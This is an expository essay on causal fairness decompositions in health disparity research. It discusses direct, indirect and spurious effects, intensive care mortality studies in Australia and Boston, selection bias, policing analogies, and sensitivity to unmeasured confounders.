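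The Boston data contain no measure of wealth, so the influence of poverty can end up in the direct and indirect effects instead of the spurious effect. The two countries' spurious effects therefore don't measure quite the same thing, even though both analyses use the same graph.

### A household variable that gives away a person's sex

Two analyses of the Adult income data by Berarducci and colleagues show how much one doubtful choice can matter, although the data are not about health. The disparity was mostly direct in the first analysis but 97% spurious in the second, where "relationship" accounted for practically all of the spurious effect and native country for almost none.

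The dataset's documentation, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), lists six values for "relationship": wife, own child, husband, not in family, other relative and unmarried. If a husband were a woman in the same household, the entry would be different. Sex therefore affects this variable, whether or not it affects the chance of marrying, so the variable cannot be a confounder.

If "relationship" were a mediator, native country would be the only confounder left, and it explains so little that nearly all of the 17-point disparity would probably count as a causal effect of sex. Berarducci and colleagues do class "relationship" as a mediator in another example, where race is the protected attribute. The two analyses together imply that race can influence whether someone is a husband but sex cannot.

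Sorting the variables correctly into confounders and mediators would not fix the lack of overlap between men and women. The software fills the gaps with a common technique called Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary person for every possible value of each variable. If the data contain no female husbands with a certain job, working hours and native country, the software adds one with a low income and one with a high income, and so estimates a 50% chance of each. It then reports a direct effect without warning the user that part of it comes from imaginary people.

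### How much disparity would remain?

Epidemiologists have long argued over what it means to adjust for income or education in a study of race. *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) proposes an answer. Suppose a study adjusts for parents' income and still finds that Black participants have worse health than White participants. Under certain assumptions, the remaining difference is the inequality that would persist if Black and White children grew up with the same distribution of family income. This interpretation doesn't require asking what would happen if someone's race changed.

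If the study adjusts for adult income as well, the result instead estimates how much inequality would remain if incomes were also equal in adulthood. In a *Rejoinder* to commentaries on the article, VanderWeele and Robinson stress that the interpretation depends on when incomes are equalised. Equalising childhood income might change a person's education, job and adult income, but equalising adult income comes too late to undo a poor childhood.

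The worked example can be read the same way. If minority patients were only as likely to be severely ill as majority patients of the same age, their death rate would fall from 13.6% to 9.6%. Majority patients with the same age distribution as the minority would have a death rate of 10.6%. Equalising severity would therefore turn a 3-point disadvantage for the minority into a 1-point advantage, which is the +1.0 in the table.

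This reading does not require deciding whether race caused the difference in severity. A hospital administrator who wants to know what earlier treatment could achieve needs to know how severity affects death, but not how the difference arose. However, the analyst must have measured every important common cause of severity and death, such as frailty. Otherwise, part of the apparent benefit of reducing severity is due to an unmeasured cause.

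VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a more ambitious reading, in which the "effect of race" is the joint effect of skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. This reading would require imagining changes to all of these and measuring everything that confounds them.

### Cystatin C and dementia

*Decomposing interaction and mediating effects of race/ethnicity and circulating blood levels* (Higgins Tejera, Ware and colleagues, 2023) studied dementia in the United States by examining cystatin C, a protein that tends to build up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The study used blood samples and cognitive tests from 9,923 participants in a national survey of older adults, and treated race as a stand-in for exposure to racism.

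Leaving aside people with milder impairment, 12% of Black participants had dementia, compared with 3% of White participants. After adjustment for age, sex and education, dementia was about 5.4 times as common among Black participants. Higgins Tejera and colleagues then divided the excess into several parts:

- The **controlled direct effect** is the disparity that would remain if everyone had a low level of cystatin C. It made up 91% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 105%.
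- **Mediation** is the part due to high cystatin C being more common among Black participants. It made up 2%, with an interval from about 0 to 4%.
- **Interaction** is the part that arises because high cystatin C seems to do more harm to Black participants. It made up 8%, with an interval from −5% to 22%.

The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding and because one small component counts as both mediation and interaction. The interval for interaction includes zero, so there is only weak evidence that cystatin C harms Black participants more. Among Hispanic participants, the controlled direct effect was also 91%, and mediation was about zero.

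A controlled direct effect of 91% covers every route from race to dementia that doesn't involve cystatin C, including poverty, strokes and heart disease, so it isn't the share of the disparity due to direct discrimination. It implies that lowering cystatin C would do little to close the gap, even if that were possible and prevented dementia.

The adjustment for education again raises the question of whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. Participants were 68 years old on average in 2006 or 2008, so many had started school in the 1940s, when much of the United States taught Black children in separate and worse-funded schools. Black participants' education was thus partly a result of racism. Adjusting for education leaves any dementia caused by poor schooling out of the measured disparity.

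Leaving education out would cause a different error. People with less schooling may have both worse kidneys and worse cognitive scores, which would make cystatin C look more harmful than it is. Education is both a mediator between race and dementia and a confounder between cystatin C and dementia. Standard mediation formulas assume that no such variable exists. *The mediating role of systemic inflammation and moderating role of racialization*, an analysis of the same survey, states the rule that race must not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

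The size of the disparity is also uncertain. Black participants with high cystatin C had 7 times the dementia prevalence of White participants with low cystatin C, after adjustment for age, sex and education. When Higgins Tejera and colleagues switched to a scoring method designed to detect dementia about equally well in each racial group, the ratio fell to 2.6.

### Allowable variables

Studies adjust for a variable like education to decide which differences between groups count as unfair, or to correctly estimate the effect of a cause, such as a treatment, on the outcome. These two purposes are easy to confuse. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019) separates them by classifying variables as "allowable" if differences due to them are fair. The analyst holds allowable variables equal across groups when measuring the disparity, and may use non-allowable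 variables only to remove confounding.

Jackson's example is a health system where Black patients more often have uncontrolled high blood pressure. The administrator wants to know how much the disparity would shrink if doctors were equally willing to intensify treatment. The following numbers are invented:

- 75% of White patients and 50% of Black patients have private insurance.
- Doctors intensify treatment for 80% of insured patients and 40% of uninsured patients, whatever their race. That works out at 70% of White patients and 60% of Black patients.
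- A patient's risk of still having high blood pressure six months later is 70%, minus 20 points with intensified treatment and minus 10 with insurance.

After six months, 53% of Black patients and 48.5% of White patients have high blood pressure, a disparity of 4.5 percentage points. An analyst who considers insurance allowable compares Black and White patients with the same insurance, finds that doctors treat them alike, and concludes that there is nothing to fix.

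Jackson instead argues that treatment should depend on medical need, so blood pressure and diabetes are allowable variables but insurance is not. Doctors would then intensify treatment for 70% of Black patients too. The rate of high blood pressure among Black patients would fall to 51%, and the disparity would shrink to 2.5 points.

The analyst must still adjust for insurance when estimating the benefit of treatment, because treated patients are more often insured and insurance itself lowers risk. If the analyst ignored insurance, treatment would seem to lower Black patients' risk by 24 points rather than 20.

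In simplified form, Jackson's formula for the Black patients' new rate is

Σ P(y | x₀, a, n, m) · P(m | x₁, a) · P(n | x₀, a) · P(a),

where x₀ stands for Black patients and x₁ for White patients, a for the allowable variables, n for the non-allowable ones and m for treatment. The first term includes n, so that the estimate of what treatment does is correct. The second, the treatment rate borrowed from White patients, leaves n out, so that differences in insurance can't justify differences in treatment. The standard fairness model would put insurance in one box and use it in the same way throughout.

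One of several grounds Jackson discusses for calling a variable allowable is that no one can change it. Some people object that although a health system cannot change a patient's age, it can respond to the needs of different ages, so differences due to age are not automatically fair. Similarly, a doctor cannot undo a patient's diabetes but can treat it well, so Jackson thinks one might reasonably class diabetes as non-allowable when studying how patients fare.

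Whether a health variable is allowable also depends on the purpose of the analysis. If a regulator ranked clinics by their disparities without adjusting for existing illness, clinics serving poor and sick populations would look worse and might start avoiding complicated patients. The regulator might therefore have to treat illness as allowable. Diabetes could be allowable in a regulator's report and non-allowable in a study of the whole health system, even if both are correct about what causes diabetes.

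Jackson's treatment of age is more debatable. If Black patients are younger, which helps their blood pressure, he recommends adjusting for age so that their youth does not mask unfair disadvantages. If the marginalised group is worse off on an innate characteristic, he accepts that one might leave it unadjusted. Both choices follow from the aim of finding disadvantage, but both make the measured disparity larger. An analyst who follows this rule should state it before seeing the results and should not present the figure as a neutral estimate.

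*The Target Study* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) measures disparity without making any causal claim about race. It describes a hypothetical study that selects Black and White patients so that both groups have the same distribution of allowable variables, then compares their outcomes. Researchers don't have to imagine changing a patient's race or decide whether race affected the variables.

In the worked example, this approach gives the same three totals as the table at the start of this section. The disparity (majority minus minority) is −3.0 points with only age allowable, +1.0 with age and severity allowable, and +0.6 with nothing allowable. Choosing among these numbers requires a moral claim about which differences are fair, whereas in the standard fairness model it requires a factual claim about whether race affects severity and age. People who agree on the facts may therefore still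 choose different numbers.

### Business necessity

US discrimination law involves a similar moral choice when an employer uses the business necessity defence. Plečko and Bareinboim's *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* treats the defence as a claim that certain causal pathways from the protected attribute to the decision are acceptable, and leaves the choice of pathways to the law and social consensus.

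They turn this into a test for prediction models. Someone decides which of the direct, indirect and spurious effects business necessity justifies. Each justified effect on the model's predictions must equal the effect on the real outcome, so that the model neither hides nor exaggerates the difference, and any other effect on the predictions must be zero.

In the worked example, the direct effect is +1.0, the indirect effect −4.0 and the spurious effect +3.6. A hospital might allow a model that predicts deaths to reflect age and severity but not race itself. The direct effect on the predictions must then be zero, and the predicted death rate should be 0.4 points lower for the majority than for the minority. If the hospital treats none of the three effects as necessary, the average predictions for the two groups must be equal, which is demographic parity. If it treats all three as necessary,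 the model should reproduce the actual disparity of 0.6 points. Plečko and Bareinboim link this last case to predictive parity, which requires that patients with the same predicted risk die at the same rate in both groups.

Excusing a difference as a business necessity is more honest than calling the variable a confounder. A hospital that gives its last intensive care bed to the sickest patient can defend using severity even if racism helped make some patients sicker than others. It can class severity as a mediator, admit that race affects it, and argue that the bed should still go to whoever needs it most. Others can then dispute that argument. If the hospital's analyst classes severity as a confounder instead, the same excuse is hidden in the causal graph, where it looks like a finding about the causes of illness.

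## What did the method find in intensive care records?

In the worked example, the two groups had almost equal death rates because minority patients were younger but sicker. Plečko and colleagues found a very similar pattern in real intensive care records from two countries. They also found a puzzling direct effect.

The Australian records come from a registry that receives data from 98% of the country's intensive care units. They cover 1,035,890 admissions at 181 hospitals from 2018 to 2024, and 3.7% of the patients were Indigenous (Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander). The American records cover 38,844 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 to 2019, of whom 11.9% were African-American and the rest White. In both datasets, about one patient in 13 died in hospital.

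| Role | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | Indigenous or non-Indigenous | African-American or White |
| Confounders | Age, sex, wealth of the patient's postcode | Age, sex |
| Mediators | Predicted risk of death, diagnosis, whether the admission was planned | Organ failure score, chronic illness score, diagnosis, whether the admission was planned |
| Outcome | Death in hospital | Death in hospital |

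The predicted risk of death is a standard estimate called APACHE III, which combines age, chronic illness and test results from the first 24 hours. The results below are the majority's death rate minus the minority's, in percentage points.

| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Spurious effect | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Indirect effect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct effect | +0.5 | +1.0 |

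Minority patients died at a higher rate than majority patients in Australia and at a lower rate in Boston, but each of the three effects has the same sign in both places and differs only in size. The Australian indirect effect is large. If the 38,736 Indigenous patients had arrived with the diagnoses and severity of comparable non-Indigenous patients, about 1,050 fewer would have died, about a third of the 3,064 deaths among them.

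Adding the direct and indirect effects makes the two countries look less alike. The total causal effect is −2.2 points in Australia but only −0.3 in Boston, where being African-American hardly changed a patient's overall risk of death. The exact split between direct and indirect effects is also somewhat arbitrary, because Plečko and colleagues found that the two interact in both datasets, so their sizes depend on the order of the replacements.

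The results barely changed in two checks. In one, Plečko and colleagues dropped up to 5% of patients, choosing those with the fewest counterparts in the other group. In the other, they filled in Indigenous status for the 5.4% of Australian patients who had none on record.

### Younger but sicker

The spurious effect comes mainly from age. Minority patients were on average 13.6 years younger in Australia and 6.3 years younger in Boston, which lowered their risk of death. Indigenous patients also lived in poorer areas, which raised their risk, so age alone probably accounts for more than 1.8 points.

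Plečko and colleagues suspect that minority patients enter intensive care young because they fall ill young. If so, the apparent benefit of +1.8 is a result of disadvantage. They warn that the sign of an effect is not enough to tell whether a group suffers discrimination.

The indirect effect comes from why patients needed intensive care and how ill they were. In Australia, 69% of Indigenous patients were admitted for medical reasons rather than surgery, compared with 45% of other patients. In Boston, the figures were 75% for minority patients and 60% for other patients. Minority patients' admissions were also more often unplanned, even after adjustment for age. Both medical and unplanned admissions carry a higher risk of death. The gap in risk between unplanned and planned admissions widens with age, and the indirect effect grows with it.

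Minority patients also had worse underlying health at a given age. Indigenous patients were frailer and had higher organ failure scores. African-American patients had more chronic illness but no clear difference in organ failure scores, which may be one reason the indirect effect is smaller in Boston.

That leaves the direct effect. Among patients with the same age, sex, diagnosis and recorded severity, minority patients were more likely to survive.

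### Why would minority patients survive more often?

Taken at face value, the direct effect suggests that intensive care favours minority patients. Plečko and colleagues estimated the effect separately for four age bands and three types of admission: medical, emergency surgery and planned surgery. In both countries, the advantage appeared in medical admissions but not in surgical ones.

The researchers thought a biological difference was unlikely, because it would probably protect surgical patients too, and because Indigenous Australians and African-Americans have very different ancestry. They also doubted that unmeasured poverty explained the result, because poverty should make minority patients die more often.

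Their preferred explanation is that the two groups reach intensive care by different routes. For people with a good family doctor, early treatment prevents many medical crises, so only the crises that are hardest to treat end up in intensive care. People without one also arrive with preventable crises, which are easier to recover from.

Before the causal analysis, Secombe, Brown and colleagues (2019) had already proposed in *Equity for Indigenous Australians in intensive care* that barriers to primary and specialist care could explain why Indigenous patients were 15 years younger, had more emergency admissions and returned more often. Paul Secombe and David Pilcher worked on both studies.

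Because the registry covers almost every Australian intensive care unit, Plečko and colleagues could compare admissions with census data. At the same age, Indigenous people were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, and 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. The survival advantage appears in medical admissions, where Indigenous people are most over-represented.

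### How selection can produce a false advantage

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a majority and a minority community are the same size, and consider only people of the same age who would have the same severity score on arrival.

1. In each community, 100 people a year have a crisis that no family doctor could have prevented. Another 100 are heading for a preventable one, such as a diabetic emergency after missed insulin.
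2. Family doctors in the majority community prevent 80 of the 100 preventable crises. The minority community has no family doctor, so all 100 occur.
3. Everyone who has a crisis goes to intensive care, where staff treat all patients alike. Of those with an unavoidable crisis, 20% die. Of those with a preventable one, 5% die, because it is easier to reverse.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
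| Patients with unavoidable crises | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 20 | 20 |
| Patients with preventable crises | 20 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 1 | 5 |
| All patients | 120 | 200 |
| All deaths | 21 | 25 |
| Death rate | 17.5% | 12.5% |

The minority community had four extra deaths, all caused by its lack of a doctor. The records contain age and severity score but not whether a crisis was preventable. An analyst who compares patients of the same age and score therefore finds a direct effect of +5 points, which makes belonging to the minority look protective.

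This is selection bias, because whether a patient enters the dataset depends on both their group, which affects access to a doctor, and the kind of crisis they have. The patients in intensive care therefore differ between the two communities, even though both communities initially faced the same crises.

The example works only because preventable crises look as severe in the records as unavoidable ones. If preventable crises had lower severity scores, adjusting for severity would remove the false advantage. Plečko and colleagues must therefore assume that Indigenous patients were less ill than their records suggest, even though those records already show them as sicker than other patients of the same age.

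### Does the evidence support this explanation?

If the explanation is right, the survival advantage should be greatest where minority people are most over-represented. Plečko and colleagues tested this by comparing the two across the 12 combinations of age band and admission type. They did the same for readmission to intensive care among patients who survived their hospital stay. Readmission was more common for minority patients in both countries.

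| Patterns compared | Place | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess admissions and survival advantage | Australia | 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Excess readmissions and survival advantage | Australia | 0.74 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Excess readmissions and survival advantage | Boston | 0.81 | 0.58 to 1.00 |
| Excess readmissions and excess admissions | Australia | 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.97 |

The correlation of 0.45 is the most direct of the four tests and also the weakest. Excess admissions account for only about a fifth of the variation in the survival advantage (0.45 squared). Plečko and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling patients, which measures the uncertainty within each of the 12 cells but not the uncertainty from having so few cells. If we treat the cells as a sample of 12, the usual interval is about −0.17 to 0.81, which includes zero.

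Even that overstates the evidence, because the cells are not independent. Medical admissions differ from surgical ones in many ways, and any of these differences could produce a correlation. The age bands also do not quite match, since the youngest ends at 54 for the survival advantage and at 49 for admissions.

The stronger correlations involve readmission, which is less informative. A readmission is itself an admission, so one would expect the two to follow similar patterns. Also, only survivors can be readmitted, so if more frail patients survive in one group, more of them can return, whatever the reason they survived.

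A larger gap, which Plečko and colleagues acknowledge, is that the study has no data on how many people in each group had each disease. Suppose people in the minority community have just as good a doctor but fall ill twice as often. Their unit admits 200 patients with unavoidable crises and 40 with preventable ones, and 42 of the 240 die. Admissions have doubled, but the death rate is 17.5%, the same as in the majority, so there is no false advantage. High admission rates support the explanation only if the extra patients are easier to save, which admission rates alone cannot establish. Plečko and colleagues also note that poor primary care can itself worsen chronic disease.

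One could also check whether severity scores overstate how ill Indigenous patients are. Hanson, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *The applicability of commonly used predictive scoring systems in Indigenous Australians*, studied 442 patients with sepsis in Cairns, 145 of them Indigenous. Six scores predicted death about equally well in both groups. However, their test measured whether a score ranks patients correctly, so a score that overstated every Indigenous patient's risk by the same proportion would still pass. Median predicted risk was nearly the same for Indigenous patients (24%) and the others (23%), as were death rates (12% and 13%). But with only 17 deaths among Indigenous patients, the study could not have detected an advantage of half a point.

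Another possible explanation for the Boston result is a difference in end-of-life care. *Racial Disparities in ICU Outcomes* (2021), a systematic review, reports that many studies found less advance care planning and more intensive treatment at the end of life among Black patients. If White patients or their families more often agree to stop treatment, more White patients will die in hospital at the same severity of illness, and the analysis will show a survival advantage for Black patients. Neither dataset's list of mediators includes decisions to limit treatment.

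### A conflicting result from the same registry

A more conventional analysis of the Australian registry found the opposite. *Twelve‐month mortality outcomes for Indigenous and non‐Indigenous people admitted to intensive care* (Secombe, Brown and colleagues, 2022) used regression to compare 11,322 Indigenous patients with 319,390 others from 2017 to 2019. After adjustment for factors including age, diagnosis and severity, Indigenous patients had 11% higher odds of dying in hospital (95% interval 1% to 22%). At the average death rate, that is roughly 0.7 percentage points more deaths, whereas the direct effect implies 0.5 points fewer. Their odds of dying within a year of admission were 24% higher.

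The 2025 paper does not discuss this conflict, although the two studies share Secombe and Pilcher as authors. Several differences in method could account for it:

- **Planned admissions.** The regression's list of adjustments does not include whether an admission was planned. Planned admissions made up 41% of the total for non-Indigenous patients and 22% for Indigenous patients. If planned patients do better than their scores suggest, omitting this variable makes Indigenous patients look worse off.
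- **Diagnosis.** The regression used eight broad categories, and the causal study used a longer list.
- **Remoteness.** The regression adjusted for how remote a patient's home was, and the causal study did not. About 52% of Indigenous patients lived in outer regional or remote areas, compared with 14% of the others.
- **Hospital.** The regression allowed for differences between individual hospitals. The causal study did not include the hospital as a variable.
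- **Averaging.** The regression gives one odds ratio for all patients, while the direct effect averages over the kinds of patient found in the minority, most of whom were medical admissions.

Running both methods on the same patients with the same variables would show which of these matters. Until then, the Australian direct effect is too uncertain to support much of an explanation, because a reasonable change in the adjustments might reverse its sign. The indirect effect is more certain because it is five times as large and fits the fact that Indigenous patients have more emergencies and worse chronic health.

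Errors in recording who is Indigenous add to the uncertainty. Among patients who died within a year, the registry and the national death index often recorded Indigenous status differently. When Secombe and colleagues also counted as Indigenous anyone whom the death index listed as such, the excess in 12-month odds of death rose from 24% to 55%. Because the death index contains only people who have died, this correction can add Indigenous deaths but not Indigenous survivors, so the true figure is probably lower than 55%.

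### Follow-up studies

In *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, Plečko (2026) followed patients for 180 days after admission and counted deaths outside hospital. The study used 249,958 Australian admissions from January 2023 to July 2024, including 10,436 admissions of Indigenous patients. Each of the three effects favoured the same group as before. The indirect effect reached almost 3 percentage points by day 50 and kept growing. The direct advantage for Indigenous patients grew until about day 50 and then levelled off. Overall survival differed little between the groups, and from day 80 the 95% interval for the disparity included zero.

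This makes it unlikely that the Australian advantage arises only because Indigenous patients die after leaving hospital instead of during their stay. But the study is not an independent replication, because it uses the same registry and causal graph as the earlier study and covers years that the earlier study also covered. Plečko also names remoteness and genetic variation as possible unmeasured confounders.

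Patients who die cannot be readmitted, so Plečko estimated how often patients would have been readmitted if none had died, under several assumptions about how closely the risks of death and readmission are linked. The direct effect still pointed to more readmissions among Indigenous patients, but the result was less certain, with a margin of error too wide for a firm conclusion.

Research elsewhere has had mixed results. *Incidence and outcomes of critical illness in indigenous peoples*, a meta-analysis of 15 studies from Australia, New Zealand and Canada, estimates that Indigenous patients have a 14% higher risk of death in intensive care, with an interval from 2% lower to 34% higher. In New Zealand, Māori patients are on average 13 years younger than European patients but still more likely to die within 180 days, so their younger age does not hide the disparity, according to Te Ao Māori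 News' *Damning ICU report reveals systemic inequities for Māori health* (2022).

In *Evaluating equitable care in the ICU*, Struja, Matos and colleagues (2025) used causal methods to study three life-sustaining treatments in the United States and found no difference in the treatments' results by race or ethnicity. This is consistent with the view that the important differences arise before patients reach intensive care, although a treatment that works equally well in two groups may not be equally available to both.

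### Can records of selected people reveal discrimination?

Researchers who study policing have argued over the same problem. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, point out that police records include only people whom officers chose to stop. If officers stop White people only for serious matters but stop Black people for trivial ones, the White people in the records will be more threatening on average. Officers may then seem to use force equally, or even to favour Black people, when they are biased against them. Majority patients in the intensive care example resemble the White people in these records, because only the more serious cases in each group are recorded.

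The resulting error can be large. In New York data from 2003 to 2013, a standard analysis implies that racial bias led police to handcuff about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people. After correcting for biased stops, Knox and colleagues put the number at about 56,000. Their correction depends on an estimate of how many stops were discriminatory, which the records do not show.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that selection need not prevent analysts from detecting discrimination if the question is narrow enough. They consider prosecutors deciding whether to charge people the police have already arrested. An arrest may depend on how the officer perceived a person's race, but it happens before the prosecutor perceives it. If the analyst has all the information that influences the prosecutor, comparing similar case files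 can show whether prosecutors discriminate, even if the arrests were biased.

The required condition is subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded features, race must be unrelated to how prosecutors would decide if they believed the person was Black, and to how they would decide if they believed the person was White. Gaebler and colleagues tested this in simulations with 25 combinations of bias in arrests and charging. The analysis recovered the true amount of bias in charging when it included the police report, however biased the arrests were. It underestimated that bias when the report was left out, and they conclude that the real problem is missing variables.

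Knox, Lowe and Mummolo responded to an early draft by Gaebler and colleagues in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. They argue that subset ignorability is almost never true. If police stop minority civilians for jaywalking or assault but White civilians only for assault, the assumption requires officers to be equally violent towards jaywalkers and attackers. In a later version, Gaebler and colleagues accept that discrimination is harder to measure when the same person makes both decisions, such as an officer who stops someone and then uses force.

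Each side is partly right about the intensive care example. If the analyst could tell from the records which crises were preventable, they would find that both groups had death rates of 20% for unavoidable crises and 5% for preventable ones. The false advantage would disappear, as Gaebler and colleagues predict. Without that information, the comparison would be valid only if both kinds of crisis were equally deadly, which is the sort of coincidence that Knox and colleagues reject.

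In intensive care, as in the prosecutor's office, different people control the earlier and later stages, which here are access to family doctors and treatment in the unit. But subset ignorability is harder to defend for deaths than for criminal charges. A prosecutor decides from a file, most of which an analyst can often obtain, whereas a patient's death depends on the state of their body, which a few scores and a diagnosis describe only roughly.

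Besides, this defence covers only the direct effect, because it treats everything that happened before admission as background, including chronic illness and severity. The indirect effect measures how race affected those factors, but the registry excludes people who stayed well enough to avoid intensive care. The indirect effect therefore describes differences among admitted patients, which may not match the effect of race on illness in the whole population.

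*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that this difficulty affects causal fairness methods in general. Standard models of law school admissions assume that the men who applied would have resembled the women who applied if they had been born female, but some of those men might never have applied. Similarly, some Indigenous patients would never have needed intensive care if they had been non-Indigenous, so it is unclear what their death rate in intensive care would have been.

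The best remedy is information about the people who are missing. *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* (Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst, 2025) uses differences in how readily officers make arrests to estimate the racial make-up of everyone at risk of arrest in Chicago and Seattle. Hospital researchers could try something similar with units that differ in how readily they admit patients. They could also link the registry to family doctors' records, as Secombe and colleagues suggested in 2019, to see directly who had received earlier care.

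### The Indigenous Intensive Care Equity Radar

Plečko and colleagues turned the admissions analysis into a map of Australia, the Indigenous Intensive Care Equity Radar. For each area, it shows how much more likely Indigenous people are to enter intensive care than other residents, after adjustment for age. The map has five categories:

| Excess risk of admission | Category |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
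| 10% to 50% | Moderate |
| 50% to 100% | Substantial |
| 100% to 200% | Severe |
| Above 200% | Extreme |

Indigenous people were more than four times as likely to enter intensive care in parts of south-west Perth, and up to ten times as likely in parts of the northern outback of Western Australia. Plečko and colleagues intend the map to help find places where Indigenous people may lack primary care.

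The map needs only counts of patients and residents, so it does not depend on the disputed direct effect. Health officials can use it to choose areas to investigate, but it does not explain why a ratio is high. A high ratio could reflect poor primary care, more disease, more injuries or hospitals that admit patients more readily. Ratios for areas with few Indigenous residents may also vary widely by chance. The counts of Indigenous patients and residents also come from different sources, hospital records and the census.

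A low ratio is even harder to interpret. Indigenous Australians were 14% less likely to enter intensive care after planned surgery, and Secombe and colleagues attributed this to difficulty in getting operations. An area where Indigenous people have too many emergencies and too few planned operations could have a ratio near 1, which would appear on the map as no excess risk. Separate maps for medical, emergency surgical and planned surgical admissions would avoid this.

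## How far can an unmeasured cause change the result?

Hospital records don't show whether earlier care could have prevented a patient's crisis, and this omission may account for the survival advantage of minority patients in intensive care. They also tend to lack income, housing, access to a doctor, and aspects of illness that severity scores miss. Which of the three effects a missing variable distorts depends on which other variables it connects.

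| What the hidden cause connects | Example | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Group and death | One group happens to live near better hospitals | Part of the spurious effect counts as direct |
| Group and severity | One group happens to live in damper housing, which makes people ill | Part of the spurious effect counts as indirect |
| Severity and death | Frailty | The direct and indirect effects are wrong by equal and opposite amounts |

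Low income can do all three, because it is associated with race, makes people ill and may leave them less able to recover.

The first two rows assume that race did not cause the difference in hospitals or housing. If race did cause it, hospital quality is an unrecorded mediator, and the direct effect includes its influence by definition. The figure is then correct, but it does not show that staff treat equally ill patients differently. Access to a family doctor is probably an unrecorded mediator too. If it affects both how ill people are on arrival and how well they recover, it also causes the error in the third row.

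### The size of the error

Suppose a hidden cause raises the risk of death by d, and the share of patients who have it is p higher in the majority than in the minority. If the cause is unrelated to age and severity within each group, the difference p also holds among patients of the same age and severity, so the estimated direct effect (majority minus minority) is too high by d × p.

In the worked example, the direct effect was +1.0 points. An unmeasured cause that adds 5 points to the risk of death and is 20 percentage points more common in the majority would account for all of it (5 × 0.2 = 1.0), and the true direct effect would be zero. If the same cause were 20 percentage points more common in the minority, it would hide part of the effect, which would really be +2.0 points.

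If the hidden cause is more common in the majority for reasons unrelated to race, the missing point must be added to the spurious effect, which rises from +3.6 to +4.6. The total causal effect then changes from −3.0 to −4.0, so the harm to minority patients is larger than estimated from the records.

### A hidden cause unrelated to race

A hidden cause can bias the estimated direct effect even if it is equally common in both groups. For example, a dataset might contain 100 majority and 100 minority patients of the same age. Half of each group is frail, but the dataset doesn't record frailty. In the majority, 40% of frail patients and none of the others are severely ill. In the minority, worse living conditions raise these figures to 60% and 20%. Patients of either race have a 2% risk of death, plus 20 percentage points if they are severely ill and 8 if they are frail.

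| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill and frail | 20 | 30 |
| Severely ill, not frail | 0 | 10 |
| Frail, not severely ill | 30 | 20 |
| Neither | 50 | 40 |
| Death rate, severely ill | 30% | 28% |
| Death rate, not severely ill | 5% | 4.7% |

Staff treat everyone alike, so the true direct effect is zero. But an analyst without data on frailty finds a higher death rate among majority patients at both levels of severity. Averaged over the minority's mix of severity, the difference is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.33, so the estimated direct effect is +1.0 points. The estimated indirect effect is −5.0 points instead of the true −4.0. The two estimates still add up to the correct total causal effect of −4.0 points.

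The error arises because severe illness has two causes here, frailty and poor living conditions. Majority patients had to be frail to become severely ill, while a quarter of the severely ill minority patients were not frail. When patients of equal severity are compared, the majority patients are therefore frailer on average than the minority patients.

The rule d × p still works if p is the difference among patients of equal severity. Among those patients, frailty is on average 12.5 percentage points more common in the majority, so d × p is 8 × 0.125 = 1.0. But an analyst who knew only that frailty was equally common in both groups would set p to zero and conclude that frailty did not affect the result. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis*, criticise an earlier method of their own for a similar reason. Researchers using that method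 had to guess how much more common a hidden cause was in one group at a given level of the mediator, a difference that is hard to interpret when group membership affects the mediator.

### Would data on poverty strengthen the intensive care finding?

Plečko and colleagues argue that adding data on wealth, which the Boston records lack, would probably increase the direct effect in favour of minority patients, currently estimated at +1.0 points in Boston and +0.5 in Australia. Poverty raises the risk of death and is less common in the majority, so under the rule d is positive, p is negative and the estimate is too low. If poverty added 5 points to the risk and was 20 points more common among minority patients, the true Boston figure would be +2.0.

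This argument holds only if poverty raises the risk of death among patients of the same age and recorded severity. Plečko and colleagues state that wealthier patients are less likely to die, but that could be because they arrive less ill. At a given severity, wealthier patients could be more likely to die. If the direct effect comes from preventable crises, as Plečko and colleagues suggest, poor patients may do better than their scores predict. Adding poverty to the analysis would then shrink the minority's advantage.

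Poverty may well have both effects, and nobody can tell from first principles which is larger. Researchers could run the Australian analysis with and without postcode wealth and see which way the direct effect moves, but they would still miss differences in wealth between people in the same postcode.

The estimate could instead be too high, if majority patients are sicker than minority patients with the same score in ways the data don't record. Plečko and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that Indigenous patients' "actual condition was less severe than the data showed". The two invented communities used earlier to illustrate selection bias fit the rule exactly. Unavoidable crises carried 15 points more risk than preventable ones, and made up 83% of the majority's admissions but 50% of the minority's. Multiplying 15 points by the difference in shares, 0.33, gives the false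 advantage of 5 points.

A much smaller difference would erase the direct effect in the real data. Suppose some unrecorded aspect of illness adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death. It would erase the Boston effect if it were 10 percentage points more common among majority patients than among minority patients of the same age and recorded severity. In Australia, a difference of 5 points would erase the effect. Some recorded characteristics, such as the type of admission, differ by more than that between the groups. Differences among otherwise similar patients are probably smaller, but 5 or 10 points would not be surprising.

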